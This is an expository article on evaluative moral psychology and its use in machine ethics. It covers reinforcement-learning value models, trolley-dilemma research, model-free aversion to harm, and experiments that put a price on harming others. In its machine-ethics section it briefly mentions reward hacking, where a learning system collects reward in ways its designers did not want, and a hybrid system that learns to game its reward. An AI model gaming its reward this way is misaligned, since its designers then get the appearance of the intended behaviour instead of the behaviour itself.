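# Evaluative Moral Psychology and Its Use in Machine Ethics

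## What evaluative moral psychology studies and what machine ethics wants from it

Evaluative moral psychology is the empirical study of how people assign moral value to actions, outcomes and agents. Researchers study how a person comes to judge one thing morally better or worse than another, and how that judgment competes with price, comfort, habit and whatever else the person cares about. Machine ethicists, who try to build moral decision-making into computers and robots, have taken an interest in the subject because they need some account of what to build.

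Valuation is the mostly unconscious process of assigning worth to things relative to a goal and a context. Assigning moral value to an action is one case of it. For example, a shopper has bought the same running shoes for years because they fit and don't cost much, and then she learns that the manufacturer withholds wages from its factory workers. The shoes still fit, and she may like them as much as ever, but she now thinks buying them is worse because of what the company does to people. She has assigned moral value to the purchase, and she might then pay more for another brand or buy the shoes anyway and feel uneasy. She can also judge the company and her purchase differently, and may think the company is rotten but her single purchase is nearly harmless.

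The phrase "evaluative moral psychology" comes from *Passing the Moral Turing Test*, a one-page conference abstract by the philosopher Julia Haas (2020). Haas proposed that researchers first study human moral cognition using principles from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science concerned with agents that learn from reward. They would then use principles from the resulting psychology to design artificial systems whose moral conduct could pass for a person's. As an example, she sketched a small simulated world in which an agent learns to trade off profit against fair dealing. She made the plan conditional on being right about how the human mind works.

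The term "evaluative moral psychology" is still rare. Here it means all empirical research on how people assign moral value, including the large share that does not draw on reinforcement learning, which is a broader use than Haas's. This research is part of the much larger empirical literature on moral psychology, which Malle and Robbins, in *Modern Moral Psychology*, put at more than six thousand articles since 2010. They distinguish this literature from an older branch of philosophy that is also called moral psychology and often has a normative purpose.

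Normative questions concern what is good or bad, while descriptive questions concern what people judge to be good or bad. *Morality*, an encyclopedia article by H. Clark Barrett (2026), observes that cognitive scientists have mostly studied the descriptive questions. A survey could establish that four in five shoppers mark down the shoes, but not that buying them is wrong. Majorities have been wrong before. *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, by Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), points out that until a century and a half ago people in considerable parts of the world broadly agreed that slavery was acceptable. Barrett adds that anyone who takes right and wrong to be products of human minds and societies can still expect facts about human judgement to help answer the normative question. Someone who thinks moral facts hold regardless of what people believe has less reason to expect this.

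*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) notes that the word "value" can mean either what people see as desirable or an ethical principle. An engineer who promises a machine with human values may therefore have promised either. Reinforcement learning adds a third, technical meaning.

### Reward, value, policy and prediction error

A reinforcement-learning agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, in return. Reward measures how desirable a state or an action is in itself. Value is the total future reward the agent can expect from a state or an action, with later reward discounted. Haas, in *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, separates the two with a cup of coffee. Drinking it is rewarding. Grinding the beans almost certainly isn't, but grinding has value because it is a necessary step on the way to the coffee. In symbols:

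V(s) = E[r1 + γr2 + γ²r3 + ...]

Here s is a state, such as standing in the kitchen with whole beans, and V(s) is its value. The terms r1, r2 and r3 are the rewards on the next three steps. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces rewards more the further away they are. E is the expectation, an average over possible outcomes weighted by their probability. Suppose grinding and brewing each bring a reward of 0, drinking brings 10, and γ is 0.9. With whole beans the value is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10, or 8.1. With ground beans it is 9, and with a full cup it is 10.

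All these figures depend on a policy, a rule that determines which action the agent takes in each state. For example, ground beans have no value if the policy is to grind the beans and then stop.

An agent that starts with poor estimates can improve them through prediction errors, which are the differences between the reward received and the reward expected. If the beans are stale and the cup yields 6 where the agent expected 10, the error is −4. An agent that corrects its estimates by half the error each time then lowers the value of a full cup to 8. The next morning, the ground beans lead to a cup worth 8, which makes them worth only 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. The agent had valued them at 9, so it lowers their value by half the difference, to 8.1. The morning after that, it lowers the value of the whole beans too. This is temporal-difference learning, in which the error includes the value of the state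 just reached as well as any reward. Haas borrows a comparison from the computer scientist Richard Sutton, in which a forecaster gives a 90% chance on Monday that it will rain on Saturday, and only 60% on Tuesday. The forecaster can lower Monday's estimate at once without waiting for Saturday.

In principle, moral cases fit this vocabulary. A trader who deals fairly because customers then come back assigns value to fair dealing without finding it rewarding. One who is just as fair to a stranger passing through town seems to find it rewarding in itself. The two traders usually can't be told apart, and anyone who wants to reproduce human fairness in a machine has to decide which one to copy.

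### Machine ethics and artificial moral agents

Machine ethics deals with what machines do, whereas computer ethics deals with what people do with their computers. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) gave an everyday example in *Why Machine Ethics?*. Colin Allen had driven from Texas almost to the Pacific coast of California before he tried to buy fuel with a particular credit card. The card company's computer classified the purchase as suspicious and flagged his account, and he had to phone someone to get the flag removed. They conceded that being refused fuel is not a serious moral matter, but an automated medical system might refuse someone a life-saving operation.

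An artificial moral agent is an artificial system designed to make moral decisions and act on them. The term does not imply that the system is conscious or responsible. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor distinguished four kinds of agent. An ethical impact agent merely has effects that matter morally, as a digital watch does if it gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has safety or security built into its design, like a cash machine that checks the balance before it pays out. An explicit ethical agent can identify ethical information in varied situations and work out what to do, even when principles conflict. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (mental states that are about things), as normal adult humans do. Moor wanted the field to aim for explicit ethical agents because he thought full ones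 might never exist and implicit ones were too limited a goal.

Some writers find this use of "moral agent" too thin. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) reserves the term for genuinely moral beings and rejects building them as a way to align machines with human values, partly because autonomous moral agents might have different values from people. Tolmeijer and colleagues, who surveyed 49 papers describing 48 systems, avoided the term and wrote of "ethical machines". Much of this disagreement is about terminology, but the concern about different values also applies to moral agents in the thin sense, because a machine that makes moral decisions can make ones its designers would reject.

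Allen, Smit and Wallach's *Artificial Morality* (2005) distinguished top-down, bottom-up and hybrid ways of building artificial moral agents. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) still applies this scheme to current models.

Top-down designers write moral knowledge as rules or an ethical theory for the machine to apply. Regulators can read the rules, and the machine's behaviour is fairly predictable. But rules can contain words that are hard to define. Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics forbids a robot to harm a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) observe in *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents* that defining harm for an open-ended robot remains a great challenge, because the word means such different things in different places. Rules can also conflict, as when one of Asimov's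 robots stands motionless because moving in either direction would bring it closer to breaking a law, which leaves its human colleagues in danger. Tennant and colleagues cite experiments in which real "ethical" robots got stuck in a similar way. A more recent top-down method is for developers to give large language models written specifications, with instructions such as protecting people's privacy. This method depends on the model's ability to work out what a general instruction requires in a particular case.

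Bottom-up designers supply examples, feedback or consequences and let the machine learn. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's ratings of their answers, works this way. So does Delphi, a system trained on 1.7 million human annotations of everyday moral situations. A machine can learn preferences that nobody could have put into words, but it may also learn the wrong rule. Or it may collect reward in a way its designers did not want, which engineers call reward hacking.

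Hybrid designers combine explicit principles with learning. GenEth, for example, used the views of ethics experts to learn explicit rules for choosing between options in a medical case. Tennant and colleagues describe the field as a continuum with most of the work at the two ends. They argue for the middle, because learning would add flexibility to a rule-based system while the rules kept it under control. That is plausible, but a hybrid could just as well combine an ill-defined principle with a reward that the system learns to game.

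*Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), a systematic review, finds that work applying reinforcement learning to machine ethics rose steadily from 2020, with the most in 2023. Early machine ethicists mostly worked top-down from an ethical theory, but the reinforcement-learning researchers in the review generally follow no specific moral theory. They still need a source for their rewards, and human psychology is one candidate.

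### The translation problem

Haas described the translation problem as that of putting findings about human norms and values into a form a machine can use. Suppose a company wants a purchasing program to follow a shopper's scruples. The rule "Avoid firms that mistreat their workers" is easy to write, but applying it requires deciding what counts as mistreatment, whether a subcontractor's conduct counts against the brand, how good the evidence has to be, and how much extra to pay for the alternative. The shopper settles such questions every week but probably couldn't state her answers.

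Allen and colleagues wrote in 2006 that engineers are very good at building systems for well-specified tasks, but that moral behaviour has no clear task specification. Tennant and colleagues explain why. A program that sorts photographs can learn from correct answers, but moral assessments vary with the person giving them, the moment and the setting, so a clean set of labelled examples is often impossible to obtain. The machine must also apply what it learns to situations that nobody sampled. Expressing a principle in numbers can also distort it. A utilitarian machine needs some measure of well-being, and Tolmeijer and colleagues note that the choice of measure can change the outcome.

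Some researchers hope to avoid writing principles down. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) discusses machines that imitate good conduct, and an evolutionary method in which designers test many candidates in a simulated social world and keep the ones that seem most moral. Both methods still need human judgement, but at a different stage, because somebody has to recognise good conduct.

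Some philosophers object that consulting psychology confuses the ethics people have with the ethics they should have. Allen and colleagues anticipated this objection and replied that excluding psychology takes a premature stand on open questions, such as whether emotional reactions are a crucial part of normal moral development. Their reply is fair, but it gives engineers a reason only to study how people manage to be moral, not to copy the verdicts people reach.

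Reinforcement learning seemed promising because scientists already used it both to build machines and to study minds. Computer scientists build agents out of rewards, values and policies. In the mid-1990s, neuroscientists found that temporal-difference learning closely describes the firing of dopamine neurons, cells in the brain's reward system that respond when things turn out better or worse than expected. Neuroeconomists, who study how the brain makes choices, then treated subjective value as a common currency in which people compare unlike things, such as money and mental effort. If people weigh fairness in that currency too, then a measurement of how much profit someone will give up to be fair is close to something an engineer could program into an agent. *How the evaluative nature of the mind might help in designing moral AI*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's account of a seminar by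 Haas, says that machine learning supplied the study of the mind with notions of reward and value, and that findings about the mind could in turn give computer scientists ideas for design.

How far reinforcement learning can connect psychology and machine ethics depends on how literally one takes it as an account of the mind. Many machine-learning researchers hold no view about brains. Haas suspects that reinforcement learning captures something special about minds like ours, but allows that one can treat it as a useful framework for thinking about decisions, whether or not neurons carry it out. On that weaker reading, psychologists and engineers share a vocabulary but still have to check that a word such as "reward" refers to the same thing in a person as in a program.

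Reward in particular may not translate between machines and people. A machine's designer chooses its reward to communicate what the machine should achieve, but nobody awards a person points for telling the truth. A person's own mind has to work out the value of a sensation such as the taste of an apple, a puzzle that the researchers Juechems and Summerfield named the paradox of reward. Evolution may have supplied mechanisms for basics such as food and water, and people may also find reward in getting closer to goals they set themselves, but Haas leaves the matter open. Before any translation in moral cases, researchers therefore need to find out empirically how harming someone, or dealing fairly with them, becomes punishing or rewarding for the person who does it.

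## How actions acquire moral value through learning

Much of the research on how people come to find harming others unpleasant starts from two hypothetical cases. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five workers, and a bystander can flip a switch to send it down a side track, where it will kill one person. In the push case, the bystander is standing on a footbridge beside a heavy man and can save the five only by pushing him off so that his body stops the trolley. Both actions kill one person and save five. Most people accept flipping the switch, but about 90% consider the push impermissible, as Ayars reports in *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?* (2016).

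Psychologists like this pair of cases because the number of deaths stays the same while the action changes. They usually call the refusal to push "deontological", after ethical theories in which some actions are wrong in themselves. They call the willingness to push "utilitarian", after the theory that the right action is the one that does the most good overall. A person can give either answer without holding any ethical theory.

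The psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues attributed the difference to a division between emotion and reason. On their account, harming someone up close sets off an automatic emotional reaction, which overrides the calculation that five lives are worth more than one. Flipping a switch sets off little emotion, so people follow the calculation. Evidence from patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region that helps bring emotion into decisions, supports this account, because they are more willing than other people to endorse the push. A distracting mental task also slows people's utilitarian answers, but only in cases that resemble the push.

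In 2013 another psychologist, Fiery Cushman, argued that emotion and reason were the wrong way to divide the mind. Knowing that five is more than one doesn't move anybody to act unless they also care about the five, so the supposedly rational side needs feeling too. The emotional side also needs a good deal of information. People judge a harm more severely if the agent uses bodily force, or if the harm is a means of saving the others rather than a side effect. Whatever produces the aversion must therefore respond to how the action is carried out and what it is for.

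Later writers have made similar concessions. *Rethinking Moral Judgment* (2026) discusses a police chief who had to decide whether to threaten a kidnapper with torture in order to find a child. It concludes that reason and affect contribute to such judgements in different degrees but do not differ in nature. *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023) still defends two distinct processes, mainly on evidence from brain lesions, but accepts that the dilemmas do not set a fast process against a slow one.

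### Valuing actions and valuing outcomes

Cushman took his replacement from reinforcement learning. In model-based learning, an agent builds a causal model of its surroundings and values each action by the outcomes the model predicts. In model-free learning, the agent attaches a value directly to each action, based on the rewards and punishments that followed it in the past. Model-free values take little computation to use, because the agent only has to look up the values of the available actions. But they contain no information about why an action is good or bad, so they adjust slowly when circumstances change.

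Experiments with rats illustrate the difference. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then feeds it until it loses interest in food and puts it back beside the lever. Under some conditions the rat starts pressing again, because pressing has kept its value even though the rat no longer wants the food. Under other conditions the rat leaves the lever alone, as a model-based learner would. Together, these results suggest that rats have both kinds of learning.

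Cushman proposed that people also use both model-based and model-free values, and that the two conflict when pushing one person in front of a trolley would save five others. On his account, a person's causal model predicts one death instead of five, which supports pushing. The model-free value of pushing people comes from earlier pushes, in playgrounds or in films, most of which ended with somebody crying or in trouble. Flipping switches has no such history, so nothing opposes the causal model when a switch would divert the trolley.

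This also suggests how harming others comes to feel punishing. Cushman drew on a theory of psychopathy by James Blair and colleagues, who hold that signs of distress such as crying are naturally unpleasant to witness. A child who hits or insults people repeatedly sees these signs and comes to dislike the actions themselves. Psychopaths react less to other people's distress and have trouble learning to avoid actions that turn out badly, whether or not morality is involved.

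The simplest model-free learning rule is:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Q is the value of an action in a given context, r is the reward that follows it, and α (alpha) is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that determines how far each experience shifts the value. The term in brackets is the prediction error. For example, suppose a child has no feeling either way about pushing people, so Q starts at 0. Suppose also that each push brings a punishment of −10 and that α is 0.3. The first punishment moves Q to −3. The second moves it by 0.3 × (−10 + 3), or −2.1, to −5.1. The third brings it to −6.57. The steps get smaller because the child increasingly expects the punishment.

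Years later the child, now grown up, is standing on the footbridge. The causal model gives pushing a value of +4, for the net number of lives saved, and doing nothing counts as 0. If w is the weight on the model-based value, the total value of pushing is:

w × 4 + (1 − w) × (−6.57)

With w at 0.5, the total is −1.285 and the person refuses. With w at 0.7, it is +0.829 and the person pushes. The verdict changes at a w of about 0.62, even though the facts of the case and the person's history stay the same. More punishment in childhood can make the person refuse even with w at 0.7, since eight punishments lower Q to about −9.4. In the switch case, the model-free value is 0, so any w above zero favours flipping the switch.

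These figures put a playground scolding and a human life on one scale, but the theory does not specify their relative weights. It predicts which features of a case should make people more likely to refuse, and that people who rely more on their causal models should refuse less often. It cannot predict from first principles that nine people in ten will refuse. Whether a value learned in the playground should influence a decision in the footbridge case is a separate, normative question.

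Model-free values depend on context. The same swing of a hammer can have a positive value when aimed at a nail and a negative value when aimed at a shin. The "action" can also be abstract, such as adopting a goal. Someone who makes coffee every morning may value the step "get milk" without working out each time what the milk is for. Cushman used this idea to explain why people object more to harm as a means than to harm as a side effect. To push the man, the bystander has to adopt "harm this man" as a step in the plan, and adopting such a step has usually led to bad outcomes. Diverting the trolley requires only the step "divert the trolley", which has no history of bad outcomes.

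He gave a similar explanation for the difference between doing and allowing. People generally think it is worse to poison someone than to withhold an antidote, even if the victim dies either way. In the brain circuits that support habits, punishment mostly gives the punished action a negative value and does little to give holding back a positive one. Doing nothing therefore has hardly any model-free value, and condemning a fatal omission takes more deliberate thought. In one brain-imaging study, condemnation of harmful omissions rose with activity in regions associated with cognitive control, but condemnation of harmful actions did not.

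Hardly anyone has direct experience of pushing a man off a bridge, so the theory requires that people acquire model-free values by watching others or by being told what happens. Ayars calls the evidence for model-free learning from observation tentative. Some studies have found the expected prediction-error signals in the relevant part of the brain, but others have not, and the signals tend to be weaker than those from direct experience.

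### The Pavlovian system

*Models of morality* (Crockett, 2013) presented a closely related theory in the same year and added a third, Pavlovian system. Pavlovian responses are reflexes that make an animal approach what it expects to be good and withdraw from, or freeze before, what it expects to be bad. People can learn what to expect, but the response itself is fixed. If a dilemma brings to mind screams and gore, the reflex is to hold back, which in the footbridge dilemma means not pushing the man.

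To isolate the effect of physical contact, Crockett compared the push with a trapdoor case, in which the bystander flips a switch that drops the man through the footbridge onto the track. His body stops the trolley in both versions, but people object less to the trapdoor. Crockett's explanation is that pushing a person has a worse history than flipping a switch and also produces stronger expectations of something horrible. In computational models of this kind, researchers add up the values from the three systems and convert the total into a probability of acting. If doing nothing has a value of 0 and pushing has a total value of V, one common form is:

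P(push) = 1 / (1 + e^(−V))

The probability of pushing is about 22% for the invented total of −1.285 above and about 70% for the total of +0.829. The model therefore allows for disagreement between people, and for one person to answer differently on another day.

Crockett's explanation of means and side effects differs from Cushman's. Planning involves following branches of possible events, and people tend to stop following a branch when they reach something bad, even if there is a larger reward further along. Researchers call this pruning. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that saving five people is worth +5, killing one is worth −1, and pruning halves the weight of everything on the affected branch. When the trolley goes down a side track, the death and the rescue are on separate branches, so pruning affects only the death, and flipping the switch is worth 5 − 0.5 = 4.5. In the trapdoor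 case, the rescue happens because of the death, so both are on the same branch, and the action is worth (5 − 1) / 2 = 2.

The pruning experiments Crockett relied on concerned planning in general, and applying them to morality was a proposal. Crockett pointed out that drugs that enhance serotonin function make people more deontological, which fits the proposal because serotonin seems to be involved in predicting bad outcomes. Stress also makes people more deontological, and it shifts control from model-based to model-free learning. But Greene's account could accommodate both findings, since stress plausibly interferes with careful reasoning too.

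### Pretend harm and real shocks

A study of simulated harm provides stronger evidence that people value actions separately from outcomes. In *Simulating Murder* (2012), Cushman, Gray and colleagues asked volunteers to fire a fake gun into the experimenter's face, smash a baby doll against a table and hit a "leg" that was a plastic pipe under the trousers, all of which the volunteers knew to be harmless. The researchers measured the narrowing of blood vessels away from the body's core, which accompanies aversion. *Simulating Murder* reports that this response was larger in people who performed the actions than in people who watched them or made equally strenuous harmless movements. People with stronger aversive reactions were also less willing to endorse harm in a moral dilemma.

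Observers could also picture a dead experimenter, so if the thought of the outcome caused the reaction, they should have reacted about as strongly as the people who performed the action. Pulling a trigger might make the imagined result more vivid, but the simpler reading is that the action itself had become unpleasant.

Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014) then examined which kind of aversion goes with moral judgement. They asked people how upset they would feel in two sorts of situation. According to a summary in The Jury Expert, some items involved actions that looked harmful but were not, such as stabbing a fellow actor with a retractable stage knife or shooting at a consenting friend behind bulletproof glass. Others involved harm that nobody had inflicted, such as seeing someone step on broken glass. The participants also judged dilemmas in which one person could be killed to save many.

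In the first experiment, aversion to harmful actions and aversion to their outcomes both predicted people's judgements. Over the whole series, aversion to the actions strongly predicted refusing to sacrifice one person for many, even when the questionnaires were two years apart, while aversion to the outcomes was a weak predictor at best. In *Aversive for Me, Wrong for You* (2013), Miller and Cushman conclude that people condemn others' harmful actions partly because they would hate to perform those actions themselves. Ayars points out that the evidence shows only a correlation. Someone firmly attached to the rule "do not harm" might condemn pushing one person to their death to save many and also dislike waving a stage knife, without the dislike causing the condemnation.

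In the virtual-reality experiments in *Simulating Moral Actions*, participants made the push either with a robotic device that gave them physical feedback or in an immersive simulation with a device that felt like a human body. They pushed more often than people who only read the story, the opposite of what should happen if the feel of pushing were what put people off. One suggestion is that people who can see the five victims give more weight to their deaths, though this fits the immersive experiment better than the one that relied on touch. The results are compatible with action aversion, since a person can find an action horrible and still do it, but they show that this aversion is not always the strongest influence.

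None of these experiments measured learning as it happened. Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2020) studied it using electric shocks in *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*. They analysed data from 36 people who each made 272 choices. In some blocks the shocks were for the participant, and in others they were for a stranger. At the end, each received a tenth of the shocks accumulated for them.

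Every trial had two steps. The participant chose one of two images, which led to one of two coloured zones, and then chose between two pictures in that zone and saw whether the result was a shock. Each image led to its usual zone about 70% of the time and to the other zone about 30%. Suppose image A usually leads to the blue zone, but this time it leads to yellow, and a shock follows. A model-free learner avoids image A on the next trial because a shock came after it. A model-based learner chooses A again, because the shock came in the yellow zone and the other image is more likely to lead there.

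Participants used both model-free and model-based learning. The researchers estimated a weight for each condition, from 0 (purely model-free) to 1 (purely model-based). It was 0.55 when participants were protecting themselves and 0.45 when they were protecting the stranger. After hurting the stranger, they were especially likely to abandon the image they had just chosen, even if an unusual transition had caused the shock. This neither helped nor harmed the stranger, since in simulations both kinds of learning led to about the same number of shocks.

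Lockwood and colleagues could not fully exclude the possibility that people think less hard on a stranger's behalf. They consider it unlikely because participants took as long over the stranger's trials as over their own, and because they behaved no differently after outcomes without a shock. The difference between 0.55 and 0.45 is modest, and behaviour in both conditions was a mixture.

The link to moral judgement was mixed too. People who more strongly rejected harming some to help others were more model-free when learning for the stranger, with a correlation of 0.37. This fits the theory, but the analysis was exploratory and the sample small. The participants also judged how wrong 23 harmful actions were. Under Cushman's theory, model-free learners should base these judgements on how unpleasant the action would be to perform. Instead, several measures of model-free learning were associated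 with judgements based on how much the victim would suffer. Lockwood and colleagues note that model-free learning responds directly to recent outcomes, which may explain the result but also makes "model-free" correspond less closely to "action-based".

The images in that task had no moral meaning until a shock followed. Tahmasebi, Maier and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning*, put a dilemma at the first step instead. Each of their 130 participants made 125 decisions about a runaway wagon full of pathogens and explosives. They could send it towards a reservoir, where it might give about 100 people a disease that kills 2% of its victims, or down a closed track, where it might kill a colleague. Pilot participants split about evenly between the two. Most thought that someone who follows rules would choose the reservoir and someone who weighs consequences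 would choose the closed track. In 30% of trials a computer error sent the wagon the opposite way, and either destination could turn out well or badly.

Participants mostly repeated their choice whatever happened. When the wagon had gone where they sent it, they did so 90.2% of the time after a good outcome and 87.0% after a bad one. After a computer error, the figures were 88.6% and 88.7%, so the outcome made no difference. A purely model-free learner would have ignored the error, while a purely model-based one would have responded to it by repeating its choice more often after a bad outcome than after a good one. The average weight on model-based learning was 45%, but it varied widely between people.

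Tahmasebi and colleagues interpret this as learning about strategies, in which people come to rely more on rules or more on weighing costs and benefits. They acknowledge that participants may have learned only about a track or a keyboard key. If their interpretation is right, following a rule and weighing consequences can each be an "action" with a model-free value. Model-free learning would then sometimes make people more utilitarian.

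### Aversion, history and intention

Many things are aversive without seeming wrong. Ayars imagines Sam, who is drinking coffee in his favourite café when an armed robber comes in and threatens the customers. The prediction error is very large, and Sam may never want to enter a café again. But he is unlikely to think that other customers are behaving immorally, or to feel guilty if he does go back. The volunteers who fired fake guns are also a problem for the theory. They had the kind of aversion that is supposed to explain moral condemnation, but presumably none of them thought the pretend shooting was wrong.

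One could reply that people's knowledge that the fake gun was harmless overrode their aversion to firing it. Ayars answers that people also know that pushing the man leads to a better outcome overall, yet they still condemn it. Ayars thinks the cases differ because pushing the man breaks a rule against intentionally harming people, and firing a fake gun does not. Ayars therefore suggests a hybrid theory in which people judge an action wrong when they recognise that it breaks a rule and also feel an aversion that gives the rule force. This seems right to me for these examples, but it gives up much of the original theory's simplicity.

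Cushman's proposal was appealing partly because it explained moral judgement through ordinary learning, without assuming that people have complicated moral rules in their heads.

If learning explains the refusal to push, people with different histories should also disagree about it, but Ayars doubts that they do. Children as young as three condemn the push, and people of different cultures, religions and levels of education give much the same answer. Because boys use and watch more violence than girls, one might expect males to be more averse to pushing, but in a study of 8,778 people men were slightly more willing to push than women. If the aversion is learned, pushing the man with a long pole should seem less bad because it is an unusual way to harm someone, yet people condemn it just as much.

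Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. A boy who pushes people a lot may often win or have fun, so he isn't necessarily punished often. A few bad experiences might also be enough to produce the aversion, and nearly every child has those. But if almost any childhood would produce the same aversion, differences between childhoods can't be used to test the theory.

*Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* (Maier, Cheung and Lieder, 2025) reports four experiments in which 2,328 participants faced a series of 13 realistic dilemmas and saw the consequences of each choice. Random assignment determined whether following the moral rule always turned out well and weighing costs and benefits always turned out badly, or the reverse. In the first experiment, the share choosing the cost-benefit option rose from 51.8% to 68.2% when that option brought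 success, and fell from 55.7% to 44.3% when following the rule did.

The learning carried over to real donation decisions, so people had not just memorised which answers worked. This shows that a history of outcomes can change moral choices, which is the general claim Ayars found poorly supported, but it doesn't show that childhood punishments explain the aversion to pushing. Participants were learning which decision strategy to rely on, and may have done so by model-based as well as model-free learning.

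The theory has more difficulty explaining the role of intention. The bystander who flips the switch knows that someone will die. Cushman's explanation compares "harm a person" with "divert a trolley", but Ayars argues that the right comparison is between harming someone on purpose and harming someone knowingly. Model-free learning could distinguish between these only if it ignored foreseen side effects, or if intended harms had usually led to worse consequences than foreseen ones.

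It is hard to believe that learned aversion applies only to intended harm, or that only intended harm is punished. Someone who has learned not to touch fire should also hesitate to reach through it for dropped food, although touching the fire is then only a side effect. And a child who grabs something from a crowded shelf, knowing that everything else will fall and break, gets into trouble without having intended the breakage. Miller and colleagues found that aversion to harmful actions weakly predicted objections to flipping the switch in the trolley problem, which suggests that foreseen harm has a negative value too. Crockett's pruning account avoids this objection because it depends on where the death comes in the chain of events, not on a difference in past punishment.

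### How many systems, and which are automatic

By 2015 Cushman was combining the habitual system with moral rules that people learn from others, which is close to the hybrid Ayars recommends. Haas has argued that two components are still too few, and that moral cognition depends on three or more decision-making systems whose interactions produce its characteristic features. Haas thinks such an account would also predict moral failures better. The shopper who disapproves of a shoe company but buys its shoes anyway might be an example, if habit and planning favor different choices and the shopper acts on habit.

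People do seem to have Pavlovian reflexes as well as habits and plans, so the argument for more than two systems is reasonable. But a theory with three systems and adjustable weights can fit almost any verdict after the fact, so researchers would have to measure each system's contribution separately to test it. Lockwood and colleagues and Tahmasebi and colleagues fitted models that divided learning into only model-based and model-free parts, so their results cannot show whether a Pavlovian system also contributed.

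Another common assumption is that model-free evaluations are automatic and model-based ones deliberate. Melnikoff and Kurdi (2025), in *Model-based algorithms shape automatic evaluative processing*, tested this assumption in three experiments with 2,572 people. In an earlier study, participants learned that choosing one fictional social group led to a shape and then to a gain in points, while choosing another led to a different shape and a loss. The experimenters then swapped which shape led to the gain and which to the loss, without showing the groups again. Participants' automatic preference for the first group did not change, which suggested that the preference was model-free.

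Melnikoff and Kurdi repeated the procedure, also asking for moral judgements, and got the same result. Participants thought the group that had first brought gains was morally better, and still thought so after the swap. People using a causal model of the social world might well favour a decent group over a nasty one regardless of a few points. However, the moral preference was slight, so this explanation would not be convincing without the other two experiments.

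Those experiments replaced the groups with pinecones and seeds. Participants used them to fuel a machine that gave a piglet food or water. One made the piglet grow and the other made it shrink. After 20 rounds, some participants learned that food and water had swapped effects, and others learned that the prize would now go to the smallest pig. Participants did not choose between pinecones and seeds again before the test, so purely model-free values should not have changed. On a test that infers preferences from how quickly people sort words and pictures, the score in favour of the originally better fuel was 0.38 without any change, 0.21 after the swap and 0.22 after the new goal. On a second test, which measures how a briefly shown picture affects people's reaction to an abstract painting, the score was 0.21 without any change and 0.03 after either change.

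Lockwood and colleagues inferred from their shock experiment that people may avoid potentially harmful actions automatically. Melnikoff and Kurdi reply that one can't tell whether a process is automatic from the kind of learning behind it. Their evidence removes a general reason for assuming that quick moral reactions must come from stored punishments. However, it concerns piglets, and an automatic horror of killing might be less flexible than an automatic liking for pinecones.

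The two kinds of learning may also be less separate than the trolley cases suggest. In a computer architecture called Dyna, an agent uses its causal model to simulate experiences and then updates its model-free values as if they had happened. Melnikoff and Kurdi think this could explain their results, and Crockett had already suggested that people could acquire an aversion to violence they have never committed this way. A sheltered child could come to hate the idea of pushing someone off a bridge by imagining it. This would answer part of Ayars's worry about history, but it would make the theory harder to test, because researchers can't easily count the punishments a person has imagined.

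The best-supported part of Cushman's theory is that people value actions as well as outcomes, and that experience changes both kinds of value. The evidence does not support treating every refusal to push, or every quick reaction, as a model-free habit. A learned aversion is also not enough to make a moral judgement. An agent that had only the value −6.57 for pushing people could not distinguish its objection to the push from Sam's dislike of cafés. It would need something like a rule about harm to do so.

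## How moral value is measured in choices about pain, money and fairness

Cushman's theory doesn't specify how heavily a learned aversion counts against the lives a person could save. Experimenters can measure how much a moral consideration counts by offering people trades. Suppose a woman refuses to give a stranger ten electric shocks for £4 but agrees to do it for £6. Her price per shock is between 40p and 60p, and a few more offers would narrow the range. She doesn't need to know the figure herself, and if the money and the shocks are real, she has to give up money to look kind.

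Participants may choose inconsistently, for example by turning down an offer and then accepting a slightly worse one ten minutes later. Researchers therefore write a formula with an unknown weight and search for the value that makes each participant's whole set of choices most probable.

### The price of a shock

Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2014), in *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making*, used this method to compare the value people put on their own pain and on a stranger's. According to the University of Oxford's *Most people would rather profit by harming themselves instead of others*, each of 80 pairs consisted of a decider and a receiver, who didn't know each other's identity. The experimenters adjusted the shocks to each person's pain threshold to make them mildly painful but tolerable.

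The decider then sat alone at a computer and made 150 to 160 choices, such as between 7 shocks for £10 and 10 shocks for £15. The shocks went to the decider in half of the choices and to the receiver in the other half, but the decider always got the money. At the end, the experimenters carried out one of the choices, so any of them could have real consequences. The deciders saw the consequences of each option on the screen, unlike participants in the learning experiment by Lockwood and colleagues, who had to discover which choices hurt a stranger.

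On average, deciders gave up 20p per shock to spare themselves and 40p per shock to spare the receiver. They wanted 30p for each extra shock to themselves and 50p for each extra shock to the receiver. Crockett and colleagues called this pattern "hyperaltruistic" because most people put a higher value on preventing a stranger's pain than their own. The term describes these choices better than it describes the volunteers themselves, who gave away an average of 20% of their winnings when they could donate some to charity.

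Yu, Siegel and Crockett (2018), in *Modeling Morality in 3‐D*, give the short form of the model:

ΔV = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs

Here Δm is the extra money from the more harmful option, Δs is the number of extra shocks, and ΔV is how much better or worse that option is for the decider overall. The weight κ (kappa) is the harm-aversion parameter, and each decider has one κ for their own shocks and another for the receiver's. A decider with a κ of 0 would accept any number of shocks for a profit. As κ approaches 1, the decider gives up more and more money to avoid a single shock.

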